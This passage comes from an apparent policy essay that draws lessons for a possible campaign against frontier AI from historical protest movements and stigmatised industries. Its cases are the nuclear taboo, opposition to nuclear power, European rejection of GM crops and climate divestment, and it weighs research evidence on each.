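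Governments took some of the early steps towards a taboo. President Truman, shaken by reports from Japan, put nuclear weapons under civilian control and reserved the decision to use them for the president. In 1948 a United Nations commission classed them with chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union kept proposing a ban on using nuclear weapons, partly as propaganda against a better-armed rival. American leaders rejected the ban, but felt they had to attend disarmament talks to keep their moral standing.

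A mass movement against nuclear weapons spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan after the first American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Tests were scattering radioactive dust around the world, and scientists had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in milk. Tannenwald argues that the movement taught the public to think of the bomb as a poison as well as an explosive, made it a moral issue, and forced leaders to defend their policies. In the mid-1950s, polls began to show that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first.

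The best evidence that this feeling mattered comes from officials who wanted to get rid of it. In October 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo". The Eisenhower administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons like other munitions, and Dulles spent years arguing in public that the distinction was false. The government also watched peace groups and suppressed information about radiation. By 1957 Dulles had conceded that world opinion was not ready, and the next year Eisenhower said that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons. Neither man shared the revulsion, but both gave way because they believed other people felt it, which is close to how step 2 of the argument about AI should work.

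However, Dulles was already complaining about a taboo on atomic weapons in 1953, and that spring the State Department wanted to reduce the "moral stigma" on them. The mass movement began a year later, so the marches probably spread and strengthened a revulsion that already existed.

Countries without nuclear weapons then helped to make the taboo permanent. From 1961, non-aligned states used their new majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions calling nuclear attacks a crime against humanity. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on using the weapons by joining a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. Fear also contributed, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Tannenwald allows for luck as well, and thinks the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. Protest was one cause among several, and her method of tracing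 decisions through government records can't measure how much it contributed.

### The test ban and the freeze

The campaign against nuclear testing had a narrower aim than abolishing the bomb. Protesters signed petitions, held rallies, trespassed on weapons sites and sailed into test zones. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing in 1958. In 1963 they signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, the first international agreement to ban tests of a weapon.

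But Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, points out that the number of tests rose after the treaty, because the nuclear powers moved them underground. The treaty had dealt with the fallout that alarmed parents but had not stopped the arms race. Meyer thinks protests typically shrink once governments seem able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it.

The next large wave of protest came in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration seemed to be abandoning arms control and spoke of prevailing in a nuclear war. The nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It is an unusually close precedent for a pause on AI, which would also be a mutual halt that left existing systems in place. On 12 June 1982, about a million people, roughly 0.4% of the American population, marched in New York for disarmament. That was more than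 twice the share that attended the Tea Party rallies.

Freeze measures passed in most of the states that voted on them that autumn, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives approved a non-binding resolution in favour. The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, and Reagan won re-election easily in 1984. As the movement declined, American military spending rose and NATO placed new nuclear missiles in Europe.

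Meyer nevertheless counts the movement as a partial success. He argues that it pushed Reagan to declare nuclear war unwinnable and return to arms control, which gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room for the reforms that helped end the Cold War. The superpowers later cut their arsenals substantially. If Meyer is right, the million marchers achieved a great deal, but indirectly and in a way they could not have planned.

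Meyer's evidence is indirect because politicians rarely admit that protesters influenced them. He looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without a movement, but this method may credit protesters with changes that had other, unidentified causes. Meyer also warns that protest and policy influence each other. Large movements against nuclear weapons usually form when experts are already divided and those on the losing side turn to the public for help. A policy change after a march may therefore be partly due to the experts whose disagreement helped cause the march.

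### Whether deterrence explains the restraint

A simpler explanation for why no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945 is fear of retaliation. Tannenwald replies that the superpowers reached a stalemate only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. The United States also didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union didn't use them in Afghanistan, although none of these opponents had any. That weakens deterrence as an explanation without disproving it, since North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies who might have joined the fighting.

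The political scientist Scott Sagan instead explains non-use as a tradition that leaders follow out of prudence, partly because they don't want to set a precedent for others. Tannenwald answers that leaders themselves talked of a taboo and felt bound by it. But Dulles and Eisenhower felt bound by other people's revulsion, and deferring to voters and allies is also a kind of prudence. The two explanations overlap here, and either would allow a protest movement to restrain a leader who didn't share its morals.

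Survey experiments suggest that the public's revulsion at nuclear weapons is weaker than leaders supposed. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave Americans a fictional news report about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the same number of civilians would die either way. About 19% of people preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success. That share was 39% when the conventional strike's chance was 70%, and about half when it was 45%.

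Sagan and Valentino later surveyed Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Nearly 60% approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill two million civilians but end the war and save 20,000 American soldiers.

People who hold a taboo are supposed to refuse such calculations, but many of these respondents made them readily. Their answers may overstate what they would accept in a real crisis, because survey answers have no consequences and a news report that presents a nuclear strike as a serious option may make it seem acceptable. Leaders may also overestimate how strongly the public objects. If so, the taboo rests partly on pluralistic ignorance, like the drinking norm on the college campus, and could weaken quickly if leaders learned what the public actually thinks.

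### Stigma on use, respect for the builders

Even if the taboo is as strong as Tannenwald believes, it covers only the use of nuclear weapons. It does not stop governments from owning them, improving them or training soldiers to fire them. The American arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960 and about 31,000 in 1967, as the taboo took hold. Arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, but Meyer counts about 12,000 weapons in at least nine countries.

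The laboratories that design the weapons kept recruiting throughout. In the 1980s, while protesters gathered at the gates of the Livermore laboratory in California, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied its staff. He reports in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that the scientists included liberals and churchgoers as well as conservatives, and that they generally considered their work ethical because the weapons existed to deter war. In the early 2020s, Los Alamos, where the first bombs were made, hired thousands of people as it prepared to produce new plutonium cores for warheads.

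Revulsion at nuclear war may even have made this work easier to defend as a way of preventing it. Meyer similarly argues that arms control has helped protect the arms race, because a president who is negotiating can claim to share the protesters' aims.

Protesters did block one weapon, the neutron bomb, which was designed to kill mainly by radiation, with less blast damage. President Carter shelved it in 1978 after an international outcry. Tannenwald notes that it was hardly more inhumane than the much larger warheads already in service. People objected because it made nuclear war look more practical, so even this success depended on the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

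Campaigners have since tried to extend the stigma to possession. A UN treaty that came into force in 2021 prohibits its members from having nuclear weapons as well as using them, but no nuclear-armed country has joined.

### The movement against nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power wanted companies to stop building plants, so their campaign is a closer parallel to one against frontier AI. In 1958 Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility, announced plans for a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) lists ranchers, students, musicians and a marine biologist among the opponents. They first wanted to protect the scenery and later raised doubts about safety. The company gave up the plan in 1964.

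The best-known campaign failed to stop the nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, which began operating in 1990. About 2,000 people demonstrated at the site in 1977, and the police arrested more than 1,400 of them. The *New York Times* reported 341 protests against nuclear power between 1960 and 1995, with a peak around 1979.

The outcome looks like a victory for the protesters. Utilities cancelled almost half of the 237 reactors they had planned, and no new reactor came into service in the United States between 1996 and 2016. Yet activists often felt they were losing. Between 1978 and 1990, 42 new nuclear plants started up. Plants took many years to build, so the industry kept growing long after utilities had stopped planning more reactors.

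### Stigma and cancelled reactors

In *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* (2015), Piazza and Perretti studied why some American utilities finished their reactors while others cancelled theirs. They examined 214 reactors that were either completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000. They excluded reactors that state governments or courts had stopped, because they wanted to explain what companies chose to do. The study is also the first chapter of Piazza's doctoral thesis, *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016).

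To measure stigma, Piazza read about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on civilian nuclear power and classed each as positive, negative or neutral. The intensity of stigma in a given year was the share of articles from the previous three years that were negative. A separate measure, media exposure, was the total number of articles in those three years. The researchers also measured each company's dependence on nuclear power as the share of its generating units that were nuclear. They allowed for other influences such as fuel prices, company size and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979.

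Utilities were more likely to cancel a reactor when the stigma was more intense. A rise of one standard deviation in the negative share of coverage increased the probability of cancellation by about 13 percentage points on average, with a range of 5 to 20 points depending on the amount of coverage.

Stigma had less effect when newspapers were publishing more about nuclear power. Piazza and Perretti think that readers get used to a repeated message and stop reacting to it, so a company that survives the first wave of criticism faces less pressure later. Their main statistical model expresses the relationship roughly as

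*effect of stigma = 2.93 − 2.30 × media exposure*

where exposure is in standard deviations above or below its average, and a positive result means that stigma makes cancellation more likely. The effect reaches zero when exposure is about 1.3 standard deviations above average. The highest value in the data is about 1.6, so the effect could turn slightly negative in the years of heaviest coverage. Snoeren, in *When Too Much Is Too Much*, a summary for Bocconi University, reports such a reversal, but the 5-to-20-point range that the researchers give never falls below zero. The weakening is therefore better supported than the reversal.

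If the weakening is real, it is a problem for campaigners, who need publicity to spread a stigma. But it could also reflect timing. By the years of heaviest coverage, utilities may already have dropped their weakest projects, leaving the ones that were harder to stop.

The study's larger weakness is that its measure of stigma has only one value for each year. Every utility faced the same score in a given year, so the 214 reactors provide fewer than 30 separate readings of stigma. Anything else that changed from year to year, such as interest rates or forecasts of electricity demand, could produce the same pattern. Newspapers also report bad news about an industry when it is in trouble. If cost overruns led to both negative articles and later cancellations, stigma would appear to predict the cancellations without having caused them.

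The study also does not show that protests caused the stigma. After controlling for other factors, Piazza and Perretti found no sign that more anti-nuclear protests in a state led its utilities to cancel more reactors. In their main model, reactors in states with more protests were slightly less likely to be cancelled, although this result disappeared in some of their checks.

Another chapter of the thesis, written with Dan Wang, suggests the opposite. Utilities cancelled 82 of the 112 reactors that had a protest within 100 miles (73%) and 30 of the other 129 (23%). This comparison doesn't adjust for region, date or cost, and activists may have concentrated on projects that were already struggling. When Piazza and Wang compared the protests with one another, they found that cancellation was more likely when protesters used a wider range of tactics and kept to the single issue of nuclear power,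 but the number of protesters made no detectable difference. That counts against the idea that a march works mainly through its size.

### Why specialist companies stayed

Companies that relied more on nuclear power were less likely to cancel their reactors. For the average reactor in the study, nuclear units made up about 13% of the owner's generating units. Increasing that share by 16 percentage points reduced the probability of cancellation by roughly 13 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in stigma raised the probability by about the same amount.

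A company that depends on one activity cannot easily abandon it. A utility with two reactors and thirty coal plants can cancel a third reactor, burn more coal and remain much the same company. If most of a utility's plants are nuclear, its engineers, suppliers and plans all depend on the technology, and leaving would mean starting again as a different business. Piazza and Perretti emphasize identity, arguing that managers will not readily abandon an activity that defines the company and will try to improve its image instead. Specialized companies may therefore attract the most stigma yet be the least willing to give up the activity that causes it, which matters for AI companies that have no other business.

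Snoeren goes further and writes that stigma has a weaker effect, and can have the opposite effect, on companies that depend heavily on nuclear power. Piazza and Perretti found that specialists cancelled less often in general, but they didn't test whether a rise in stigma affected specialists differently from other companies.

Cancelling a planned reactor is a much smaller step than leaving the industry, and utilities rarely closed reactors that were already running. If stigma caused the cancellations, it limited the growth of nuclear power but left the existing plants in place.

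### What protests did to regulators and to later protests

Protest could also cost a utility money even when it didn't stop a reactor. Most American utilities were local monopolies, so state regulators decided how much profit they could earn on their investments. Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza (2022), in *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain*, found that regulators allowed lower returns to utilities that had faced anti-nuclear protests. The effect was stronger where politicians and regulators sympathized with the activists.

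The protesters had not asked for this. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that protests led regulators to examine a company more closely, which made them more likely to find rule breaches. Regulators may also have judged the company more harshly, or wanted to show that they were protecting the public. The finding supports step 4 of the argument about AI, at least for an industry whose profits a public body controls. The effect doesn't require stigma, since a regulator could cut a utility's returns to avoid political trouble without thinking any worse of its managers.

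Victories encouraged further protest. Piazza and Perretti followed 2,025 counties that had a reactor planned within 100 miles at some point between 1960 and 1995. Each cancelled reactor nearby was associated with 27% more anti-nuclear protests in a county, and each completed reactor with 14% fewer. After a reactor was completed, protests about other causes rose by about 2%, which suggests that some defeated activists moved on to new issues.

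The campaign at Montague, Massachusetts, shows how one success could lead to more protests. In 1974 a local farmer, Sam Lovejoy, sabotaged a weather tower on the site of a planned plant and turned himself in. The utility postponed the plant in 1975, and Lovejoy and others later helped found the Clamshell Alliance, which organized the protests at Seabrook. A company that gives in to protesters may therefore face more protesters at its next site. The statistics can't firmly establish this, because places with strong movements may have had both more cancellations and more protests.

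### Cost, demand and accidents

Nuclear power had several other problems at the same time. Before the oil crisis of 1973, American demand for electricity had doubled about every ten years, and utilities planned for that to continue. A utility that supplied 100 units of electricity in 1970 would have planned to supply 200 by 1980. If demand grew by only 3% a year, it would reach about 134, and two-thirds of the planned new capacity would not be needed. A utility in that position would cancel reactors even if the public supported nuclear power.

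Reactors were also becoming much more expensive. Inflation and high interest rates especially hurt projects that take a decade to build and earn nothing until they are finished. Piazza and Perretti tried to rule out cost as an explanation for their results by estimating the cost of 84 reactors. The cancelled ones were about 8% more expensive on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only ten of the 84 had been cancelled, so the comparison could have missed a large effect. The estimates also came from a formula based on features such as size and location, so they could not reflect everything that went wrong during construction.

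The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate, because activists could raise costs by demanding more complex safety requirements and by delaying projects. The American licensing system, with its public hearings and rival authorities, gave them many chances to cause delays. The French movement also held large protests, but it faced a centralized state programme and lost. In 2017 France got 72% of its electricity from nuclear power. Anti-nuclear feeling seems to have damaged the industry most where opponents had legal or political means to obstruct it.

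Accidents are the other common explanation for the decline. Three Mile Island made nuclear power a major subject of national debate, and utilities were more likely to cancel reactors afterwards. But the accident can't have started the decline, because plans for new reactors had peaked in the early 1970s and regulators approved none between 1978 and 2000. Utilities also completed 67 reactors in the 1980s and cancelled only 39. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine came too late to explain most of the American cancellations, although it strengthened opposition in Europe.

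Piazza and Perretti accept that economics and accidents may explain the nuclear industry's overall decline. They argue only that these causes can't explain why one utility cancelled a reactor when another finished a similar one. For a campaign against AI, the industry's overall decline matters more, and cost and weak demand probably did more to cause it than stigma did. Stigma may still have made it easier for managers to abandon reactors that were already a poor investment. Frontier AI companies are in a different position because demand for their products is growing fast.

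### The return of support

The stigma lasted much longer than the protests. In a 2012 study that Piazza and Perretti cite, Horlick-Jones and colleagues asked members of the public to discuss nuclear fusion, which few of them knew much about. The word "nuclear" was enough to make fusion seem tainted. Yet the same people tended to argue for the practical benefits of nuclear power, as if they knew they were expected to disapprove but didn't feel much disapproval themselves.

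Opinion has since become much more favourable. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who favour nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010, before the Fukushima accident, to 44% in 2016, then recovered to 61% by 2025. In 2025 Belgium repealed its law phasing out nuclear power. In January 2026 Illinois lifted the rest of its 1987 ban on new reactors. That same month, the company that owns the wrecked Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan, its first restart since the accident. Germany, by contrast, closed its last three reactors in 2023.

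How companies behave is better evidence about stigma than polls are, because a stigma should make others keep their distance. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Amazon, Google and Meta have also made deals with nuclear companies, largely to supply data centres for AI. These firms spend heavily on their reputations, and a generation ago they would probably have avoided a name as notorious as Three Mile Island. The name may still be a problem, however, since the owner has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center, after a former chief executive.

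People became less willing to reject nuclear power once the alternatives looked worse, although nobody had proved the activists wrong about accidents or nuclear waste. Climate change made coal and gas less attractive, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas scarce in Europe, and data centres need large amounts of electricity at all hours. A stigma on AI could fade for the same reason if people came to depend on AI for their health or income.

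If the stigma took hold in the mid-1970s and was fading by the mid-2020s, it lasted about 50 years, though its strength varied. Gallup found support for nuclear energy as high in 2010 as in 2025, so the stigma may already have been weakening before Fukushima revived it. Gallup's question is whether people favour nuclear energy, and many who do would still not want to live near a reactor.

The nuclear power industry has recovered more slowly than its reputation. After decades with almost no new orders, American companies had lost many of the workers and suppliers who knew how to build reactors. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate. Stigma that lasts long enough for an industry to lose its skills can therefore slow that industry for years after the public has changed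 its mind.

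## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) food lost its good reputation in much of Europe within about three years, without any accident, while nuclear power took more than a decade to lose its own. A GM crop has genes that scientists altered in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. The first to reach Europe in bulk were soya beans that survive weedkiller and maize that makes its own insecticide. American farmers adopted both quickly, but European supermarkets removed them from their products and European governments stopped approving new GM crops.

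### From indifference to a moratorium

Biologists first spliced foreign genes into bacteria in 1973 and had produced a GM plant by 1982. Groups such as the German Green Party and Britain's Green Alliance questioned the technology's safety in the 1980s, but most people did not know what it was. Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990. In France, the debate stayed within a small circle until late 1996, according to *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003).

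Three trigger events came within a year. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease, or BSE, had probably spread to people through beef. Late that year the first American GM soya arrived in Europe mixed with the ordinary crop, although European retailers had wanted it kept separate. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland revealed that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

Bonny argues that BSE, together with French scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood, had convinced people that companies and officials would ignore health risks to protect their own interests. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. Nobody was proposing to sell Dolly as food either, but her cloning supplied frightening images. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, recalls that within a day newspapers went from celebrating a scientific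 first to using phrases like "Hitler's dream".

Among people with a settled view, opposition to GM food across the EU rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. The table gives national figures calculated from *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

| Opposed to GM food, among those with a settled view | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 33% | 53% | 37% | 52% |
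| France | 46% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Greece | 51% | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | 53% | 75% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | 35% | 52% |

These percentages leave out roughly half of the people surveyed, who didn't answer every question or gave a mixture of answers. Among everyone surveyed, outright opponents rose only from 20% to 24% between 1996 and 1999, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. So the main change was a fall in support for GM food, and outright opponents remained a minority.

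The trigger events alone can't explain the national differences. Dutch newspapers covered Dolly and BSE too, yet Dutch opposition hardly changed until after 1999. Austrians were already hostile before the first shipments arrived.

Governments began to act in 1997, when several countries banned GM crops that the EU had approved. British supermarkets started dropping GM ingredients the following year. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began a de facto EU moratorium that lasted several years. The EU also tightened its labelling rules.

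### How supermarkets spread the stigma

British shoppers bought GM food at first. In the late 1990s Sainsbury's and Safeway sold prominently labelled cans of GM tomato purée next to the conventional kind. The GM purée was about 18% cheaper, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. Shoppers bought 1.6 million cans in two and a half years, and Times Higher Education's *A puree genius at his work* reports that it outsold the conventional purée in some stores. When controversy over GM food grew, the supermarkets stopped restocking it.

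Iceland, a frozen food retailer whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, was the first chain to turn against GM ingredients. In March 1998 it announced that its own-brand products would contain none from 1 May. The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes* reported that Iceland wanted to be known as the only big food retailer offering customers a choice. Friends of the Earth was pressing the other chains with leaflets and media campaigns. In March 1999 Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed within a day of each other, and Sainsbury's formed a consortium with Carrefour in France, Migros in Switzerland and other chains to find non-GM supplies.

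Tesco, the largest British chain, held out for a few more weeks but gave way in late April, after one in four of its shoppers said in a survey that they wanted GM products removed. Its technical director told Farmers Weekly that customers saw no new benefits in GM products (*Now Big Guns say No to GM*, 1999). Unilever, then the world's largest food manufacturer, dropped GM ingredients from its British products at the same time.

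A retailer has good reason to give in to a minority like this. Suppose five of a shop's 100 customers would go elsewhere to avoid GM soya, and the other 95 can't taste the difference. By removing the soya, the shop keeps all 100 customers and pays only to find another supplier. This cost Tesco little, because only about 150 of its 20,000 own-label products contained GM ingredients, according to The Independent.

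The pressure then moved up the supply chain. By December 1999 Tesco had written to Cargill and Archer Daniels Midland, two large American grain traders, to say it wanted GM ingredients out of animal feed as well. American soya exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, though a change in soya prices could account for some of the fall. Farmers had less reason to buy GM seed if they might not be able to sell the harvest. Investors noticed too, and some of the world's largest firms cut their spending on agricultural biotechnology or sold their agricultural divisions.

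The sociologist Rachel Schurman argues in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) that the structure of the food industry was a main reason the European movement succeeded. Seed companies sold to farmers, not to shoppers, so shoppers could not boycott them directly. Supermarkets had brands to protect and could choose among suppliers, so activists could put pressure on Monsanto, the American company that led the industry, through retailers such as Tesco. The supermarkets deferred to public revulsion at GM food, as Eisenhower had with nuclear weapons, and did not need to believe that the food was dangerous or wrong.

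The supermarkets' withdrawal of GM food also strengthened the revulsion. In Gaskell's focus groups, British people took it as proof that they had been right to worry. "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us," they said. This resembles step 2 of the argument about AI, except that people were learning from supermarkets that many of them visited every week rather than from a crowd.

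National bans on GM crops came before the supermarkets acted, so supermarkets probably did not start the turn against GM crops. But supermarkets spread it to countries and companies that might otherwise have ignored it, and they made it last. British opposition had fallen back to 37% by 2002, but the GM tomato purée did not return to sale.

### What else the campaign needed

The campaigners had allies in power, including Green parties, which held seats in several national governments in the late 1990s, and some sympathetic Christian Democrats. The EU's rules gave these allies unusual influence, because a few governments could block approvals for the whole bloc. Once countries had different bans and labels, even biotechnology companies began to want a single European standard, and the one that emerged was close to the strictest members' rules.

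GM food also offered shoppers very little. Weedkiller-resistant soya helped farmers, but any saving was too small to notice in the price of a biscuit. The same public strongly supported genetic engineering for medicines such as insulin, which shows that people were not reacting to the technique alone. Ordinary soya was an almost perfect substitute, so a family could avoid GM food without giving anything up, just as American families could stop buying apples during the Alar scare.

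The industry made matters worse. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) finds that people saw GM companies as secretive and aggressive. The companies thought of their work as humanitarian and good for the environment, so they were largely unprepared for the hostility. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998 but did not win the public over.

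Some activists also obstructed the technology directly by destroying experimental crops, often at night and without inviting reporters. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Bans and the loss of a market must explain much of that fall, but guarding a trial was also expensive. Extra security for one British wheat experiment cost £180,000. Any company that gave up a trial because of such costs was responding to the expense rather than to stigma.

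*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets*, a 2007 study of the European campaign, attributes the campaign's success to "peculiar circumstances" and calls it a rare achievement in EU policymaking. Because so many favourable conditions were present at once, nobody can tell which of them the campaign needed to succeed.

### A stigma without mass marches

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who studied the European campaign for its lessons about AI, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians. He found no demonstration against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The protests that made the news were small and theatrical. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices, and others undressed at the World Food Summit. Harrison may have missed a large march, but probably not one big enough to change opinion across Europe.

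GM food is awkward for the five-step argument because it is one of the clearest cases of a campaign helping to stigmatize a profitable technology, and the campaign did so without step 1. A protest by a dozen people in superhero costumes shows observers almost nothing about how many others agree. Europeans learned how common opposition was from newspapers, polls and empty spaces on supermarket shelves. The case therefore supports the later steps, especially the fourth, but gives no reason to think that a large crowd triggers them.

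Mass protest was not enough to end the widespread use of GM crops in the United States. In May 2013 the March Against Monsanto drew between several hundred thousand people and the organizers' figure of two million, in more than 300 cities, most of them American. Four years later, GM varieties still made up 94% of American soya and 93% of American maize. American farmers had been growing the crops for about two decades by then, so the march may have come too late.

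Small protests were still useful because they gave reporters something to film once a trigger event had made GM food newsworthy. Existing organizations such as Greenpeace could then turn the attention into petitions, lawsuits and letters to food companies. A campaign can therefore prepare for a trigger event, even though it can't control when one happens. Bonny notes that the GM food issue also rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble.

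Harrison, who has joined protests against AI, drew the comparison in 2023. He distinguishes a trigger event from what AI safety researchers call a warning shot, an incident that causes or reveals a potential for serious harm. GM food never had a warning shot, and by analogy, sudden mass redundancies or a strike by AI researchers could turn the public against AI before any system caused a catastrophe. He also notes that small AI protests had already attracted international coverage, including one outside a talk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in London that May.

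He was less hopeful about copying the supermarket campaign. AI developers were spending heavily in pursuit of distant returns, so losing some customers would hurt them less than it hurt a grocer. AI is also hard to boycott because people use it in so many products, and many of the systems are free. The biggest obstacle, in his view, was that no party in power supported a pause. Whether or not these obstacles remain today, AI has no equivalent of the supermarkets, and without an intermediary that responds to public feeling, disapproval has no obvious way to influence developers.

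Harrison also thought that AI protesters should talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice. Opponents of GM food had a villain in Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan", while critics of AI often blamed an abstract race between companies. The advice fits research showing that stigma attaches more easily when people have someone to blame. Harrison acknowledged that following it would make it harder to keep the sympathy of researchers inside the companies.

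### Why the same crops spread in America

American activists ran a similar campaign against the same crops, but Schurman and Munro (2009) conclude in *Targeting Capital* that it had a negligible effect, while the British movement effectively closed the market for GM food. One of their explanations is that fewer companies dominated grocery sales in Britain. The four largest grocers made more than 70% of supermarket sales there but only 27% in the United States, according to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a reader's summary of the article. Activists in Britain could therefore change most of what supermarkets sold by persuading four companies that were watching one another.

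American retailers were also more willing to side with the biotechnology companies, and American shoppers cared more about price and trusted their regulators more. Timing also mattered, because American farmers had already planted millions of acres of GM crops and regulators had settled their procedures when the controversy began, whereas in Europe the crops arrived as unfamiliar imports during a food scare. In 2002, about 70% of Oregon voters rejected a proposal to require labels on GM food.

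Public opinion explains only part of the difference. Gaskell and colleagues found that Canadians viewed GM food about as unfavourably as Europeans did, yet Canada grows GM crops on a large scale. Disapproval had little effect there without the retailers and vetoes that gave it force in Europe. But Britain, Canada and the United States differ in so many ways that comparing the three can't isolate any one cause.

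The stigma did spread to the United States where farmers depended on European buyers. Monsanto abandoned its GM wheat in May 2004 because many farmers in the United States and Canada feared they couldn't sell it in Europe or Japan, according to the Financial Times' *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004). Monsanto also gave up GM potatoes when food processors and restaurants worried about losing customers. But GM soya and maize continued to spread. The United States now devotes almost 600 times as much land to GM crops as the EU does, according to The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*.

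The crops were the same in Europe and America, so a difference in danger can't explain why only Europe rejected them. The scientific consensus is that the GM foods on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones. In a 2015 Pew survey, 88% of scientists called GM food safe, compared with 37% of the American public. The best-known evidence of harm came from Árpád Pusztai, a scientist in Aberdeen who said on British television in 1998 that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. He had not yet published the experiment, and the Royal Society later criticized its design and analysis.

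Evidence of safety addresses only some of the objections. Many opponents disliked corporate control of seeds or thought the technology unnatural, and even half of GM food's outright supporters said in Gaskell's survey that it threatened the natural order. Still, the case shows that stigma need not match risk. This might encourage campaigners against AI, who could succeed before experts agree on the danger. But the strength of a stigma is no evidence that they are right, and the public could come to shun a harmless use of AI while accepting a dangerous one.

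### Gene editing and the rules of 2026

Europeans have become less worried about GM food, though it isn't clear by how much. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) reports that concern about GM ingredients fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, but those figures come from different surveys, and changes in the questions may explain part of the fall. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites a smaller decline, from 86% of Europeans reluctant about GM food in 1999 to 60% in 2019. Farming has changed less than opinion. When Ichim wrote, only two EU countries grew any GM crop, and both grew the same one.

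On 17 June 2026, after years of negotiation, the European Parliament adopted a regulation that exempts many gene-edited plants from the EU's strict law on GM crops. Gene editing, which the EU calls "new genomic techniques", can alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding anything from an unrelated species. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2018 that edited plants fell under the same law as older GM crops. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the regulation the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

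The regulation creates two categories of gene-edited plants. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding will count as ordinary plants once regulators have verified them. Plants with more complex edits will still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels, and countries may ban their cultivation. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law. Organic farmers may not use edited plants from either category. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that the EU still has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

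One exclusion suggests that lawmakers narrowed the stigma without lifting it. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, a plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide can't enter the lenient category, however small the edit, and Parliament asked for this exclusion. Those two traits made the first GM crops notorious. The new name may also help the other plants, because breeders of edited wheat can avoid the word "GM".

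A coalition of 30 European farming and food organizations welcomed the regulation, so at least part of the supply chain that once acted on the stigma now wants to sell the products. Most of the rules apply only from July 2028. Even then, shoppers' reactions may be hard to judge, because bags of seed in the lenient category must carry a label but the food made from it needs no special one. Strong sales would be weaker evidence of public acceptance than sales of the tomato purée were, because people who bought the purée could see that it was genetically modified.

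## What stigma costs firms in workers and money

Supermarkets that dropped GM soya and utilities that cancelled planned reactors gave up things they could spare. Step 4 is more demanding, because stigma would have to deprive AI developers of the workers, investors and political support their main business depends on. Campaigners have tried to do this to oil companies, arms makers, cigarette makers and abortion providers, with crowds that ranged from enormous to tiny.

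### Climate marches and divestment

On 21 September 2014, more than 300,000 people marched through New York to demand action on climate change, about a thousand times as many as marched against AI in London in early 2026. Organizers counted over six million people worldwide during a week of climate strikes and marches in September 2019.

Ramelli, Ossola and Rancan (2021) found that the share prices of carbon-intensive companies fell around the first global school strike, in March 2019, which drew more people than expected. But a share price can fall because investors expect stricter laws, even if they think no worse of the company.

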